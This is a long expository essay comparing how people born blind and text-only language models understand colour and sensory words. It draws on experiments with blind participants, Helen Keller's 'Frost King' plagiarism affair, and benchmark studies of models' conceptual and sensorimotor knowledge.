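Colour is less arbitrary in objects that people make. A stop sign is red so that drivers will notice and recognise it, while a car can be almost any colour its buyer likes. A blind person who understands this can make good guesses about the colours of things that nobody has described to her. Psychologists call this kind of everyday understanding of causes an intuitive theory.

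In 2021, Kim and colleagues tested whether blind people have such a theory of colour (described in Barratt 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*). Twenty people born blind and 19 sighted people named common colours for 54 objects. Only half of the blind participants said bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. But when the researchers asked how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour, the groups gave similar answers. Both thought two strawberries or two stop signs would probably match and two books probably wouldn't.

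A blind participant might have known about stop signs because someone had told her, so the researchers also asked about things that don't exist. Participants imagined discovering an unknown people on a remote island, with green gems called "Enly" that they used for power and yellow devices called "Kanpa" that sprayed chemicals in the home. They then judged whether the next gem or device they found would be the same colour. Participants had never seen or heard of these objects, so they couldn't have remembered or been told the answer. The blind and sighted groups again answered in much the same way, which is some of the best evidence that blind people reason about colour and don't just repeat facts about it.

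The groups also gave similar explanations. For natural things, about a third of the time each group said that the thing just is that colour, and about as often they described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For objects such as stop signs, each group mentioned convention in about half of their explanations and visibility in a quarter.

In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Marina Bedny, the study's senior researcher, says the work suggests that talking to people is a better way to learn why things have the colours they have than to learn which colours those are. Locke's followers would have expected the opposite, with blind people picking up isolated facts and missing the deeper understanding.

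Hauptman and her colleagues gave 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults the names of 60 manufactured objects and asked how many colours each was likely to have. They paired objects of about the same shape, so that having many colours helped one do its job but was useless or distracting in the other. For example, they paired a fairy tale book with an instruction manual, and fruit sweets with mild painkillers.

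Both blind and sighted people gave more colours to the fairy tale books and the sweets. The average correlation between a participant's estimates and those of a sighted comparison group was 0.59 for blind participants and 0.72 for sighted participants. Asked why, one sighted participant said the fairy tale books at home were colourful. A blind participant said that such books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. Another explained that a manual would need one colour to be easy to find among other booklets.

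These explanations fit the idea that blind people infer colours from what the maker wanted, but people can also think of a reason after they have given an answer. A blind person may have heard children's books called colourful many times. We can't work out from the estimates alone how often people were inferring and how often they were remembering, so the imaginary island is the better test of this.

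### GPT-4 counts colours

The researchers asked the same questions of a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that had learned only from text. Like people, it gave more colours to the objects that needed them, and by about as large a margin. Its estimates correlated with those of individual blind and sighted participants at about 0.5 on average, which is fairly good agreement, but weaker than the agreement among people. Its largest error was for scrapbooking tape, to which it gave far more colours than either group of people did.

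For each pair, the researchers subtracted the number of colours in the plain object from the number in the colourful one. GPT-4's differences correlated at 0.60 with the blind group's but at only 0.23 with the sighted group's, and with 30 pairs a correlation of 0.23 could easily be chance. The blind and sighted groups' differences correlated at 0.51.

Hauptman and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colour from language in partly different ways. They may be right, but these figures seem to be weak evidence. GPT-4 matched the blind group at least as well as the sighted group did, as we might expect if blind people and GPT-4 had both got their knowledge from language. The study can't show whether GPT-4 used anything like a theory of what makers want. Hauptman and colleagues leave this open, noting that a model with so much text and memory could also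 imitate human inference by other means.

The explanations that GPT-4 gave don't settle it either. It wrote that most instruction manuals "I've seen" have a base colour, another for accents, and black text. It had never seen one, and had presumably picked up the phrase from people who had. A blind participant's explanation is better evidence because it can draw on her own life. She has handled booklets and searched for one among others, she knows what it is like when something catches her attention, and she has tasted fruit sweets of different flavours. She needs language to tell her that colour can do the work of a label or attract a child, but she already knows what labels and attention are. A text-only model has to get all of this from text. [How well later models do on colour, sound and touch is a separate question.]

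### Two stores of colour knowledge in the brain

If blind people learn about colour from words, their brains must store this knowledge somewhere that doesn't depend on having seen colours. In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, Wang, Men and colleagues (2020) compared how the brains of sighted people and people blind from birth or early life represent the colours of objects. They found that both groups represent these colours in the upper part of the anterior temporal lobe, near the front of the brain's side. Sighted people also represent them in a region on the underside of the brain that depends on experience of colour.

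The review *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain* concludes from this and similar studies that the second store holds knowledge derived from language. Sighted people would then have two kinds of knowledge that roses are red, one from seeing roses and one from what people say about them. Blind people would have only the kind that comes from language.

Sighted people seem to need the second store as well. Neuroscience News' *Color Knowledge Tied to Language-Visual Brain Circuitry* reports that dementia patients with damage to the anterior temporal lobe have trouble with the colours of objects, even though the visual areas of their brains are relatively normal. The article describes a study of 33 stroke patients and 35 healthy people, which suggested that matching objects to their colours also depends on the connections between the language and visual systems.

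This evidence counts against the idea that colour knowledge always consists of stored visual experience. It doesn't show how good the knowledge in the second store is, because a brain scan can show where someone's knowledge of roses is stored but not how much she understands about red. To judge that, we have to go back to what blind people say and do.

### What blind people's knowledge leaves out

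The most obvious gaps are in facts that a person can't infer, such as the colour of a banana. Gaps also appear in details within a category. Kim's blind participants knew that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants reliably ranked bears as larger than cows. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that blind and sighted people differed more over how similar two birds or mammals are, such as a crow and a dove, than over how similar two places are, such as a swamp and a bay. But sighted city-dwellers may not be the right standard. According to the same study, experts and people who live closer to nature also rely less on how animals look and more on how they behave.

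Blind people may also know an object's colour without using it to group the object with others. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but ignored colour when sorting them into groups. This is reasonable for someone who chooses a tomato by its smell and firmness, but it means colour plays a smaller part in her idea of a tomato than in a sighted person's.

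Blind people vary a good deal in what they know about how colours relate to one another. As a group, they judge red to be closer to orange than to green, and their average judgements form something like the colour wheel. But Bedny and colleagues note that some blind individuals reproduce the wheel and others give answers far from it. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but to a lesser extent. They seem to have learned this association through language, though perhaps less strongly than sighted people hold it.

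None of this learning lets a blind person recognise a colour. *Current Perspectives on Abstract Concepts and Future Research Directions* gives the example of someone blind from birth who wants to match a shirt to trousers. She may know that red and orange are close and that colours say something about the person who wears them, but she can't tell by feeling the shirt whether it is red. She has to ask someone who can see it, or rely on a label or a device. Conversation also hasn't given her the experience of seeing red.

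## Telling understanding from borrowed words

A blind woman who calls a rose red learned the word from other people. She may understand much of what it means, as the experiments on colour suggest, or she may only be repeating it. Only repeating it would be verbalism, the use of words without the experience or understanding thought to give them meaning. If most blind and deafblind people use visual words this way, their fluency is not evidence that people can understand such words without sight.

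### The charge of verbalism

The American psychologist Thomas Cutsforth, who lost his sight at about eleven and attended a school for the blind, did much to spread the idea. In word-association tests, he gave blind children the names of things, and they often answered with words for how the things look. He concluded that such talk reflects vague and disconnected thought, according to *Verbal definitions of familiar objects in blind children* (Vinter, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012).

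Cutsforth partly blamed schools. A review of his 1933 book, *The Blind in School and Society*, describes his worry that blind pupils have to live in "a world of unreality" because teachers push them towards goals set for people who can see. A blind child who is praised for writing about a golden sunset will probably write about more of them, whatever the words mean to her.

His view of meaning may also have played a part. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Research Bulletin* (1966) reprints an early study in which he and R. H. Wheeler examined a blind person who pictured colours on hearing sounds. They concluded that the colour was the sound's meaning for this person, and that the sound had no meaning without the image. Someone who holds this view will naturally distrust a word that calls up no image, but by that standard "justice" and "if" should be suspect for sighted people too.

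Keller was the most famous person accused of using borrowed words. *What Helen Keller Saw* (Ozick, 2003) describes the charge as "substituting parroted words" for what she had perceived herself. Cutsforth criticised her visual vocabulary on these grounds, and the French scholar Pierre Villey made a similar complaint. Both men were blind, so their criticism couldn't be dismissed as sighted people underestimating the blind.

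Later researchers were more sympathetic. Dokecki (1966), in *Verbalism and the Blind*, argued that critics had overlooked how much of any word's meaning comes from other words. DeMott, in *Verbalism and Affective Meaning*, compared blind, partially sighted and sighted schoolchildren. The groups differed greatly in how they connected words with objects, but they gave the words much the same emotional meanings. This shows that blind children pick up other people's attitudes to things, which a child could do while knowing little about the things themselves.

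Vinter and her colleagues tested the charge more directly. They asked 44 blind children, 52 with low vision and 32 sighted children to define twelve familiar words, such as "dog", "banana" and "rain". Blind children mentioned colour or brightness in 7.9% of their definitions, compared with 23.6% for sighted children. The blind children always used such words appropriately. When defining objects they could hold, they mentioned how the object feels in 60% of definitions, compared with 9% for sighted children. They also talked more about their own lives. One child recalled that a fish her father brought home was sticky.

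These children were clearly not replacing their own experience with sighted people's words. Earlier studies disagreed about whether blind children use more sight words than other children, but this study's group was fairly large for such research. The study provides less evidence about whether the children understood the sight words they used, since a child can correctly call a banana yellow from memory.

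### The Frost King

The most damaging evidence against Keller came from her own writing. In the autumn of 1891, when she was eleven, she wrote a story about Jack Frost, his fairies and the jewels that colour the autumn leaves. Her family asked whether she had read it somewhere, and she said it was her own. She sent it as a birthday present to Michael Anagnos, the head of the Perkins Institution, who published it as "The Frost King". A Virginia newspaper then pointed out that it closely resembled "The Frost Fairies", which Margaret Canby had published in 1873.

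Sullivan had never heard of Canby's book, but she eventually learned that a friend, Sophia Hopkins, had owned a copy in 1888, when Keller spent the summer at Hopkins's house. Hopkins had entertained Keller by spelling children's books into her hand. Hopkins didn't remember this story but felt sure she had read from the book. Keller was eight that summer and had been learning words for little more than a year. She writes in chapter XIV of *The Story of My Life* that the stories meant little or nothing to her then. Apparently, she remembered long passages of barely understood English for three years but forgot that anyone had spelled them to her.

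Eight people at Perkins, four blind and four sighted, questioned Keller without Sullivan in the room. They split evenly over whether she knew that someone had read her the story. Anagnos took her side but later changed his mind and called her "a living lie", according to The Nation's *Written in Memory*.

Keller's reaction to Canby's stories makes deliberate fraud unlikely. When Sullivan read them to her in March 1892, Keller recognised them at once as her own and couldn't understand how anyone had published them before she was born. Sullivan's account in *Literary Style*, a chapter of the same book, includes another case. Keller had written in a letter of an oriole "drifting like a flake of fire", a line from a poem by Oliver Wendell Holmes.

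Keller's friends Alexander Graham Bell and Mark Twain defended her. Popova (2013), in *Alexander Graham Bell on Originality, Plagiarism, Language, and Education*, quotes Bell's remark that we are all "unconscious plagiarists" and Twain's that nearly all ideas are second-hand. These remarks answer the charge of dishonesty well, but they strengthen the doubt about her understanding. If Keller could store and reproduce elegant English that she hadn't understood when she received it, then her writing elegantly is poor evidence that she understood what she wrote.

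But a writer can understand words she has borrowed. Sullivan had noticed that Keller often remembered a phrase she did not yet understand and used it later, when she had learned enough to see where it fitted. By 1891 Keller knew far more English than in 1888, and Sullivan had just been describing the autumn leaves to her. Canby thought some of Keller's additions improved the story.

The affair frightened Keller for years. When she wrote letters, even to her mother, she spelled the sentences over to check that she hadn't read them in a book. At twenty-two she still couldn't always tell her own thoughts from other people's, because "what I read becomes the very substance and texture of my mind". She compared her writing to a patchwork that included scraps of other people's silk.

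Good readers can also mistake borrowed words for Keller's own. In a later book she writes that for her "branched thoughts, instead of pines, wave, sway, rustle". The critic Roger Shattuck took this as an intuitive description of neurons at work. In a 2004 exchange with Shattuck, Helen Vendler pointed out that Keller was paraphrasing the end of Keats's "Ode to Psyche". Shattuck replied that his reading could accommodate Keats. Perhaps it can, but knowing that Keller was paraphrasing Keats makes the sentence much weaker evidence of what she noticed about her own mind.

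### Keller's defence of her sight words

In that later book, *The World I Live In* (1908), she answers the critics. She admits that she can guess the meaning of words for sights and sounds only "from analogy and fancy", and explains how. She understands how scarlet can differ from crimson because she knows that an orange doesn't smell like a grapefruit. She can tell several roses apart even though they all smell of rose, and she supposes that shades of a colour are like that. She can smell a tree without touching it, so it doesn't puzzle her that other people can see one from a distance. To imagine the sky, she multiplies the widest reach of her touch a thousand times.

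She also thinks her critics are too strict about ordinary language. When a proofreader questioned her use of "see", she replied that he would have accepted "visit", which comes from a Latin word for seeing.

Keller could learn a good deal from her analogies about how colours are organised, such as that one colour can have many shades, but she couldn't learn the details. She couldn't work out from the smell of oranges that scarlet is closer to orange than crimson is. She says that her comparisons between seen and unseen things do "not break under the test", but she couldn't carry out that test alone. A wrong idea of crimson would seem just as good to her as a right one until someone who could see it corrected her. John Macy, who edited her autobiography, reports that she asked questions until she had a complete picture of a scene, and that her reading and Sullivan's descriptions kept her from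 misusing such words. Keller acknowledged that the idea behind her analogies might "prove erroneous".

The psychologist William James wrote to congratulate Keller on the book. Shattuck's essay in The New York Review of Books quotes his letters, in which he says that sensations make up a fairly small part of anyone's mental world and that relations matter more. This is close to the view that a word's meaning is its conceptual role. But James adds that the material behind Keller's words is "motor and tactile", while other people's may be visual. He was comparing people with different sensory material, so his argument doesn't show that a speaker could do without sensory material altogether.

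### What to look for instead of fluency

Polished sentences are poor evidence of understanding, so we need to look at what else a speaker can do with a word. We can test whether she can draw conclusions that nobody has given her, correct her mistakes, apply the word to new cases and recognise where her knowledge stops. Memory alone is little help with these tasks if the case really is new.

Keller's childhood mistakes seem to be better evidence of understanding than anything in "The Frost King". When her mother told her that her grandfather was dead, she asked, "Did father shoot him?" and said she would eat him for dinner. The only dead things she knew about were the partridges, deer and other game her father shot. Nobody is likely to have said such a thing to her, so she must have applied what she knew about "dead" to a new case, with a result that was wrong but sensible. *Written in Memory*,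 which considers whether everything she said might have been a feat of memory, instead describes slips like this as sounding more like a program's errors than a child's.

Keller could also reason about things she couldn't touch. When Sullivan told her, at age ten, that the soul is invisible, she objected that if she wrote down what her soul thought, it would become visible. She changed her mind when she was wrong, though it took two years to convince her that her dogs did not understand what she spelled to them. She also knew some of her limits. She loved to feel the vibrations of a piano but admitted that she never learned to tell one composition from another.

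These stories come from Keller and people who loved her, and Perkins had its own reasons to make its pupils look remarkable. *Education as spectacle* (2024) notes that the school had sought public support from the start, partly to raise money. Experiments with imaginary objects are a better-controlled way to test inference. A single failure is also weak evidence, since people often misapply words they understand.

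Being unable to define a word doesn't prove much either. Sullivan joked in 1888 that if her intelligence were judged by her definitions of the most common words, she would be put in the lowest class of a school for the "feeble-minded". Most of us can use "chair" or "because" far better than we can define them. Language models have sometimes defined words better than they could use them.

### Models that define a concept and then misapply it

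In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin by asking why exams work for people. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and good exam questions reveal those misunderstandings. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will define it wrongly and write every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can find out with a question or two.

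The paper defines *f* as a person's or model's way of sorting examples into those that fit a concept and those that don't, and *f*\* as the correct way. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any human *f* that agrees with *f*\* on all of them agrees with it everywhere. A model has Potemkin understanding, named after the sham villages of Russian legend, if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its *f* still differs from *f*\*. This can happen if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, in which case an exam written for people would not detect the misunderstanding.

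The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could also use the concept.

| Task | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) | About 27%, where guessing would give 50% |
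| Generate | Invent a game in which a given player has one move that is always best | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 40% |

The paper reports the classification result as 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing, so it does not mean that 55% of the answers were wrong. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly identified the mistake. The researchers also had models produce examples of a concept and later judge whether those examples fitted it. On average, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so about 32% of the time, while o3-mini did so under 2% of the time. OpenAI trained o3-mini to reason at length before answering.

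The researchers claim that no human would give GPT-4o's combination of answers. This is the weakest part of their argument, because they didn't measure how people do on the same tasks. Instead, they give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make. Some are convincing, but students do recite a definition of the sunk cost fallacy and then fail to spot it in a friend's story. Similarly, Carl, the deafblind man who began to learn language at nineteen, could sign the names of 72 pictures before he used signs to make many requests.

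Rhyme and syllables also pose a particular difficulty for a language model, because it handles tokens rather than sounds and has to work out what rhymes from spelling and from what people have written about pronunciation. A poet deaf from birth might explain an ABAB rhyme scheme perfectly and still rhyme "cough" with "bough", and we would say that she understood rhyme but couldn't hear it. But this can't explain the errors in game theory, which doesn't depend on hearing.

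The results do show that a correct definition from those models was poor evidence that they could apply the concept, which would matter more for "cruel" than for "sonnet". Models that had also used a concept correctly in some cases were only modestly more likely to succeed in later ones. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and far more capable ones have replaced them, so we can't infer from these error rates how often current models fail in this way. The method will remain useful because researchers can write new cases for each new model.

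### Memorised text and the Frost King

A model can also fail a puzzle because it remembers a similar one. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on familiar logic puzzles and then on slightly altered versions. The models often repeated the reasoning for the familiar puzzle and rarely adjusted it to the new one, which suggests that their fluent explanations came from memory.

Models can also reproduce passages from their training text. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9. The chance of producing the whole passage is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If further training on the passage raises each probability to 0.99, the chance is 37%, and at 0.999 it is 90%. The model can therefore go from almost never reproducing a passage to nearly always doing so without storing a separate copy or a record of who wrote it.

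This resembles what happened to Keller, who retained Canby's words but forgot their source. Asking the speaker is little help in either case, because neither Keller nor a model can reliably identify where a sentence came from. But Keller probably received the story only once, while models most readily memorise text that is repeated many times in their training data. She also used the story as a present for a man she loved, and she had walked among real autumn leaves.

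The discovery led her to check her sentences for years afterwards. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so if someone points out a borrowed passage, the model may apologise and then produce the same passage in another conversation. To prevent this, developers would have to retrain the model or give it some lasting record of the correction.

Memorisation is a bigger problem in judging a text-only model than it was in judging Keller. People who doubted her prose could watch her fetch her hat, sort laundry or recognise a friend's hand. With a text-only model, nearly all the evidence is more text, any of which might be borrowed. But researchers can sometimes check a model's sources far more easily than Sullivan could check Keller's. Sullivan wrote to bookshops in several cities and never found Hopkins's copy. If developers publish a model's training text, a computer can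 search all of it for a suspicious passage. A search for identical wording could miss a paraphrase, though, such as Keller's of Keats.

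## What models trained only on text know about the perceived world

A text-only model has never tasted a lemon or climbed a flight of stairs, but people have written a great deal about both. Researchers measure how much it has learned from this writing by comparing its answers with those of people who can see, hear and move. A model may do badly because it has no senses, because its developers split text into tokens, which can hide the spelling of words, or because it is weak in general. A failure supports the claim that meaning needs the senses only if neither tokens nor general weakness explains it.

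### Who still trains on text alone

The best-known American models are multimodal. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all moved to models that accept images. Kimi K3, a very large model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, also takes in images directly, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

Some strong Chinese models still work only with text. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3*, the company's flagship of August 2026, lists text as the only input. DeepSeek (2026) also gives text as the only modality of its V4 models, released in April. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws in source code, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can evidently do very difficult work without receiving pictures.

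Both companies have since begun to add image input to their models. Z.ai's *Model Overview* describes GLM-5.3-Flash as the first model in its series built to be multimodal, and DeepSeek has released an experimental version of V4-Flash that accepts images. Strong text-only models may therefore become rare.

Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 on realistic software jobs, in which the model might look for a bottleneck in a computer system, change the code, run an experiment and earn a reward if the result passed a check. In these jobs the model acts and finds out what happens, which it does not do when it only predicts the next token of a book. But its actions and their results are all text, so this training teaches it no more about the weight of a kettle than reading does.

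### Measuring what a model knows about colour

Lewis and colleagues compared people's ratings of how similar two verbs are with a model's vectors for those verbs, and researchers can do the same with colours. They usually compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Real vectors often contain thousands of numbers, but suppose a model's vector for red is (4, 1), for orange (3, 2) and for blue (1, 4). We get the cosine for red and orange by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 14, and then dividing by the product of the two vectors' lengths, √17 × √13, which gives 0.94. Suppose also that people have rated how alike each pair of colours is on a scale from 1 to 7.

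| Pair | People's rating | Model's cosine | People's order | Model's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 6 | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |
| Red and blue | 3 | 0.47 | 2 | 3 |
| Orange and blue | 1 | 0.74 | 3 | 2 |

The model puts red closest to orange, as people do, but wrongly places orange closer to blue than red is. A rank correlation measures this agreement as 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two orders and *n* is the number of pairs. Here it is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. With only three pairs, half of all possible orders would score at least as well, so this result isn't impressive. Real studies use far more pairs.

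An easier test would check only whether the vector for red is closer to orange than to blue. This model would pass it, so how well a model appears to represent colours depends partly on how strict the test is. Even a model with a perfect score, which would have arranged the colours correctly, might be unable to recognise one.

Text-only models have done well at this kind of arrangement on a larger scale. Qiu (2025) reports that models trained only to predict language develop a structure of concepts that matches human judgements and resembles patterns of brain activity. *Multimodal LLMs Can Develop Human-like Object Concept Representations* (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2025) describes a similar result for models that also learn from other kinds of data.

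In their review, Xie and Alanwar cite evidence that vision models and language models measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways as they get larger. This would be surprising if text carried little information about how the world is organised. They also cite a finding that language models recover people's boundaries between categories but lose some of the finer distinctions within them.

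### Ratings of 4,442 words

Another method uses ratings of how strongly people experience something through a particular sense or part of the body. Psychologists have collected these ratings for thousands of words. For "flower", people rate how much they experience it by smelling and how much by moving their torso. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) gave two OpenAI models almost the same instructions as the human raters and compared the models' answers with the human ratings for 4,442 words.

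When the researchers asked how strongly the model experienced a word through the senses, it kept replying that it had no body, so they had to ask how strongly "human beings" experience it instead. The study therefore measures what a model knows about people's experience, which it could know without having any experience of its own.

These are some of the correlations between each model's ratings and the average human ratings.

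| What the raters judged | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| How good or bad the thing is | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| How concrete it is | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| How easy it is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How much people experience it by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How much people experience it with the feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Both models did better on qualities such as pleasantness and excitement than on the senses and movement. GPT-4's median correlation was 0.77 for the first group and 0.57 for the senses and movement together. GPT-3.5's medians were 0.64 and 0.35.

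The published version of the study, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), adds two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. Raters often disagree with one another, so the researchers also tested whether a model agreed with an individual rater about as well as another rater did.

The four models reached the human level in 16 of the 28 comparisons on seven non-sensory qualities, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. The overall success rate falls as the questions get closer to the body, but all six successes on the senses and movement were GPT-4's. GPT-4 agreed with individual people better than they agreed with one another on sight, touch and the use of the hands and arms, and it did worst on hearing.

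A model can agree with individual raters better than they agree with one another because its answers reflect what millions of people have written, while a single rater may have odd habits, such as smelling books. This agreement is a sign of good general knowledge about people, but it doesn't mean that GPT-4 had more knowledge of touch than the raters did.

The study's title thus describes GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini better than it describes GPT-4. Whether the match with people falls steadily from non-sensory qualities to the senses to movement also depends on the company that made the model. Xu and colleagues combined the ratings and compared how each model arranged all the words. In such an arrangement, pasta might be closer to noodles than to roses, although pasta and roses both have a strong smell. OpenAI's models matched people almost as well on the senses as on the non-sensory qualities,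 but much less well on movement. Google's models did much worse on both the senses and movement, with no clear difference between the two.

The researchers suggest that movement may be hard for models because people seldom write about it, or because knowledge of it depends more on having a body. More text about movement would help if the first explanation is right, but it might not if the second is. The first seems plausible, since writers rarely mention that putting on trousers involves the legs. Meshcheryakov's pupils didn't need to be told this because they had learned it by pulling trousers on.

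Tokenization can't explain much of this failure, because the questions are about the meanings of whole words, not their spelling. GPT-3.5's general weakness probably explains a good deal of it. Its correlation for how easy things are to imagine was 0.26, lower than its score for the feet and legs, even though a reader could learn from text alone that a flower is easier to picture than justice. GPT-3.5 was fairly accurate about which words were concrete, so it may have misinterpreted the question about imagining. If so, it could have misinterpreted the questions about the senses too.

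### Did learning from pictures help GPT-4?

Xu and colleagues think that GPT-4 did so much better than GPT-3.5 partly because it had learned from images. They used human ratings to work out how closely each of the 18 qualities is connected with sight. Ease of imagining, for instance, is closely connected with sight, and taste is not. GPT-4 improved most on the qualities connected with sight, and the strength of the connection accounted for about 70% of the variation in its gains. The figure for Gemini's gains over PaLM was 26%.

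As a check, Xu and colleagues repeated the preprint's analysis with other qualities in place of sight. The pattern was weaker for qualities that had less to do with seeing, which would be harder to explain if GPT-4 had simply been better at everything.

But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways, and OpenAI has published little about them. It isn't clear that the version of GPT-4 in this study had learned from images. Hauptman and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 how many colours objects have, described the 2023 version they used as trained only on text. If that is also true of the version in this study, pictures can't explain any of its improvement. Gemini did learn from pictures and video, but it still didn't reach the human level on any sense or movement.

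GPT-3.5 also had the most room to improve on some of the qualities closest to sight, scoring under 0.3 for imagining and seeing but 0.90 for pleasantness. A model that interpreted the questions better could have produced much of the same pattern without any visual input.

### The same model with and without pictures

A fairer comparison needs two models that differ only in that one has learned from pictures. Developers sometimes produce such pairs by training a finished text-only model further on images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 30 models, including several of these pairs, in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*. The questions were all in words, so the text-only models weren't disadvantaged by their inability to see pictures.

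The main test had 1,400 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. A thousand were about sight and the rest were about hearing, touch, taste and smell. One question was how the hue of burgundy differs from red, and another was whether frying fish is louder than steaming it.

| Text-only model | Score | Score after training on images |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | 41.6% |
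| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.3% | 63.9% |

Every model improved, but only by an average of 2.3 percentage points. Size made a much bigger difference. Qwen2-72B, which has about ten times as many parameters as Qwen2-7B, scored 13 points higher, although neither had learned from pictures. A larger text-only model could therefore fill much of what looked like a gap in the smaller model's sensory knowledge.

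The small gains also don't always seem to come from the images. Training on images raised Vicuna's score by 2.7 points on questions about sight and by 5.3 points on questions about the other senses. Pictures can't directly teach a model how anything tastes or smells, so something else in the extra training probably helped. Mistral's results are closer to what training on images would be expected to produce, with a gain of 4.5 points on sight and a loss of about 2 on the other senses.

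Text-only models did surprisingly well on the senses other than sight. An instruction-trained version of Qwen2-7B scored 77.9% on them, about ten points below people. On sight it scored 35.8%, compared with 85.2% for people. If missing senses caused the model's failures, we would expect it to do badly on both, since it has none of these senses.

The questions seem to explain most of this difference. A typical question about touch asks which of four fruits has the roughest skin, and people often write that pineapples are rough. But many of the questions about sight require turning or folding a shape, or working out where someone's elbows are when they stand with their hands behind their back. One asks which way the opening of a 7 faces after a turn of 45 degrees. Few people have written down the answer, so a model has to work it out. Yang and colleagues found that models trained on images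 also had trouble with these questions, so that training was evidently not enough to teach them this kind of reasoning.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69.0% on the whole test, compared with 86.0% for people. The researchers had used the model to suggest questions, which people then selected and revised, and this could have favoured it. The human score comes from only seven graduate students. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

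### Hot, cold and the hummingbird

Yang and colleagues also tested vectors directly. They collected 349 sets of three words, such as "small", "little" and "big", and checked whether the vector for the first word was closer to that of the word with a similar meaning than to that of the word with the opposite meaning. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test is like checking whether red is closer to orange than to blue.

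BERT, a text-only model that Google released in 2018, scored highest, with about 72% right. VisualBERT, a version that also learns from pictures, scored 64%. But BERT still made mistakes about the physical world. When the researchers asked it to fill in the blank in a sentence about hummingbirds being the … birds in the world, it gave "largest" a probability of 0.47 and "smallest" only 0.13.

BERT could do well on one test and fail badly on the other because the two tests measure different things. Opposites appear in much the same contexts. People complain that soup is too hot and that soup is too cold, so a text-only model's vectors for "hot" and "cold" may end up close together, even though hot and cold soup are easy to tell apart by touch.

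This is one of the better examples of a problem caused by learning from text without the senses. But the problem is in the vectors, and a model may have learned more than the distance between two vectors suggests. A capable text-only model can easily write that hot soup burns your tongue and cold soup doesn't. The researchers also found that similar spelling and rare words distorted the vectors, and neither has much to do with touch or taste.

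### Why pictures may teach a model so little

A model that receives pictures throughout its training may still learn little from them if the words alone are enough to predict the right answer.

Xie and Alanwar found an extreme case of this in a system that controls a robot. In further training, they added a visual marker to every frame to show which task the robot should do. The system never learned to use the marker because the written instruction already provided all the information it needed.

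They also gave pairs of conflicting clues to six models that take both images and text. Many of the models' answers copied the text. The models gave more weight to the more reliable clue, but they adjusted only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer would. Sighted children, by contrast, spend years looking at things before they can read about them.

These results suggest that the small gains from pictures may reflect how developers train multimodal models more than how much a model can learn from sight. The small gains therefore don't show that the senses are unimportant. A model that needed vision for every task might learn far more from it.

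DeepSeek's experimental vision model and the text-only model it was built from are a more recent pair of the kind Yang used. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp*, a guide to running the model, DeepSeek kept the text-only model of 284 billion parameters and added a vision component of only about half a billion. DeepSeek says the new model matches the old one on text, including reasoning and knowledge of the world, and does much better on tasks involving images. On one such test, the score rose from 26.2 to 36.5.

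If that is right, sight gave the model a new ability without noticeably changing what it could do with words. But DeepSeek's tests don't cover how burgundy differs from red, or which parts of the body people use to climb stairs. Giving both versions the questions from the earlier studies would be an easy way to test whether sight has improved this kind of knowledge in a large current model.

### What letters look and sound like

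*Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* presents the H-Test, a set of ten tasks about how words look and sound. In each task, the model receives up to 50 examples that the researchers have sorted into two groups by a rule they don't reveal, and it then has to sort 200 new examples. In one task, every sentence in the first group ends with a punctuation mark. In others, each example in the first group contains a repeated word, a stray capital letter or words that read the same backwards.

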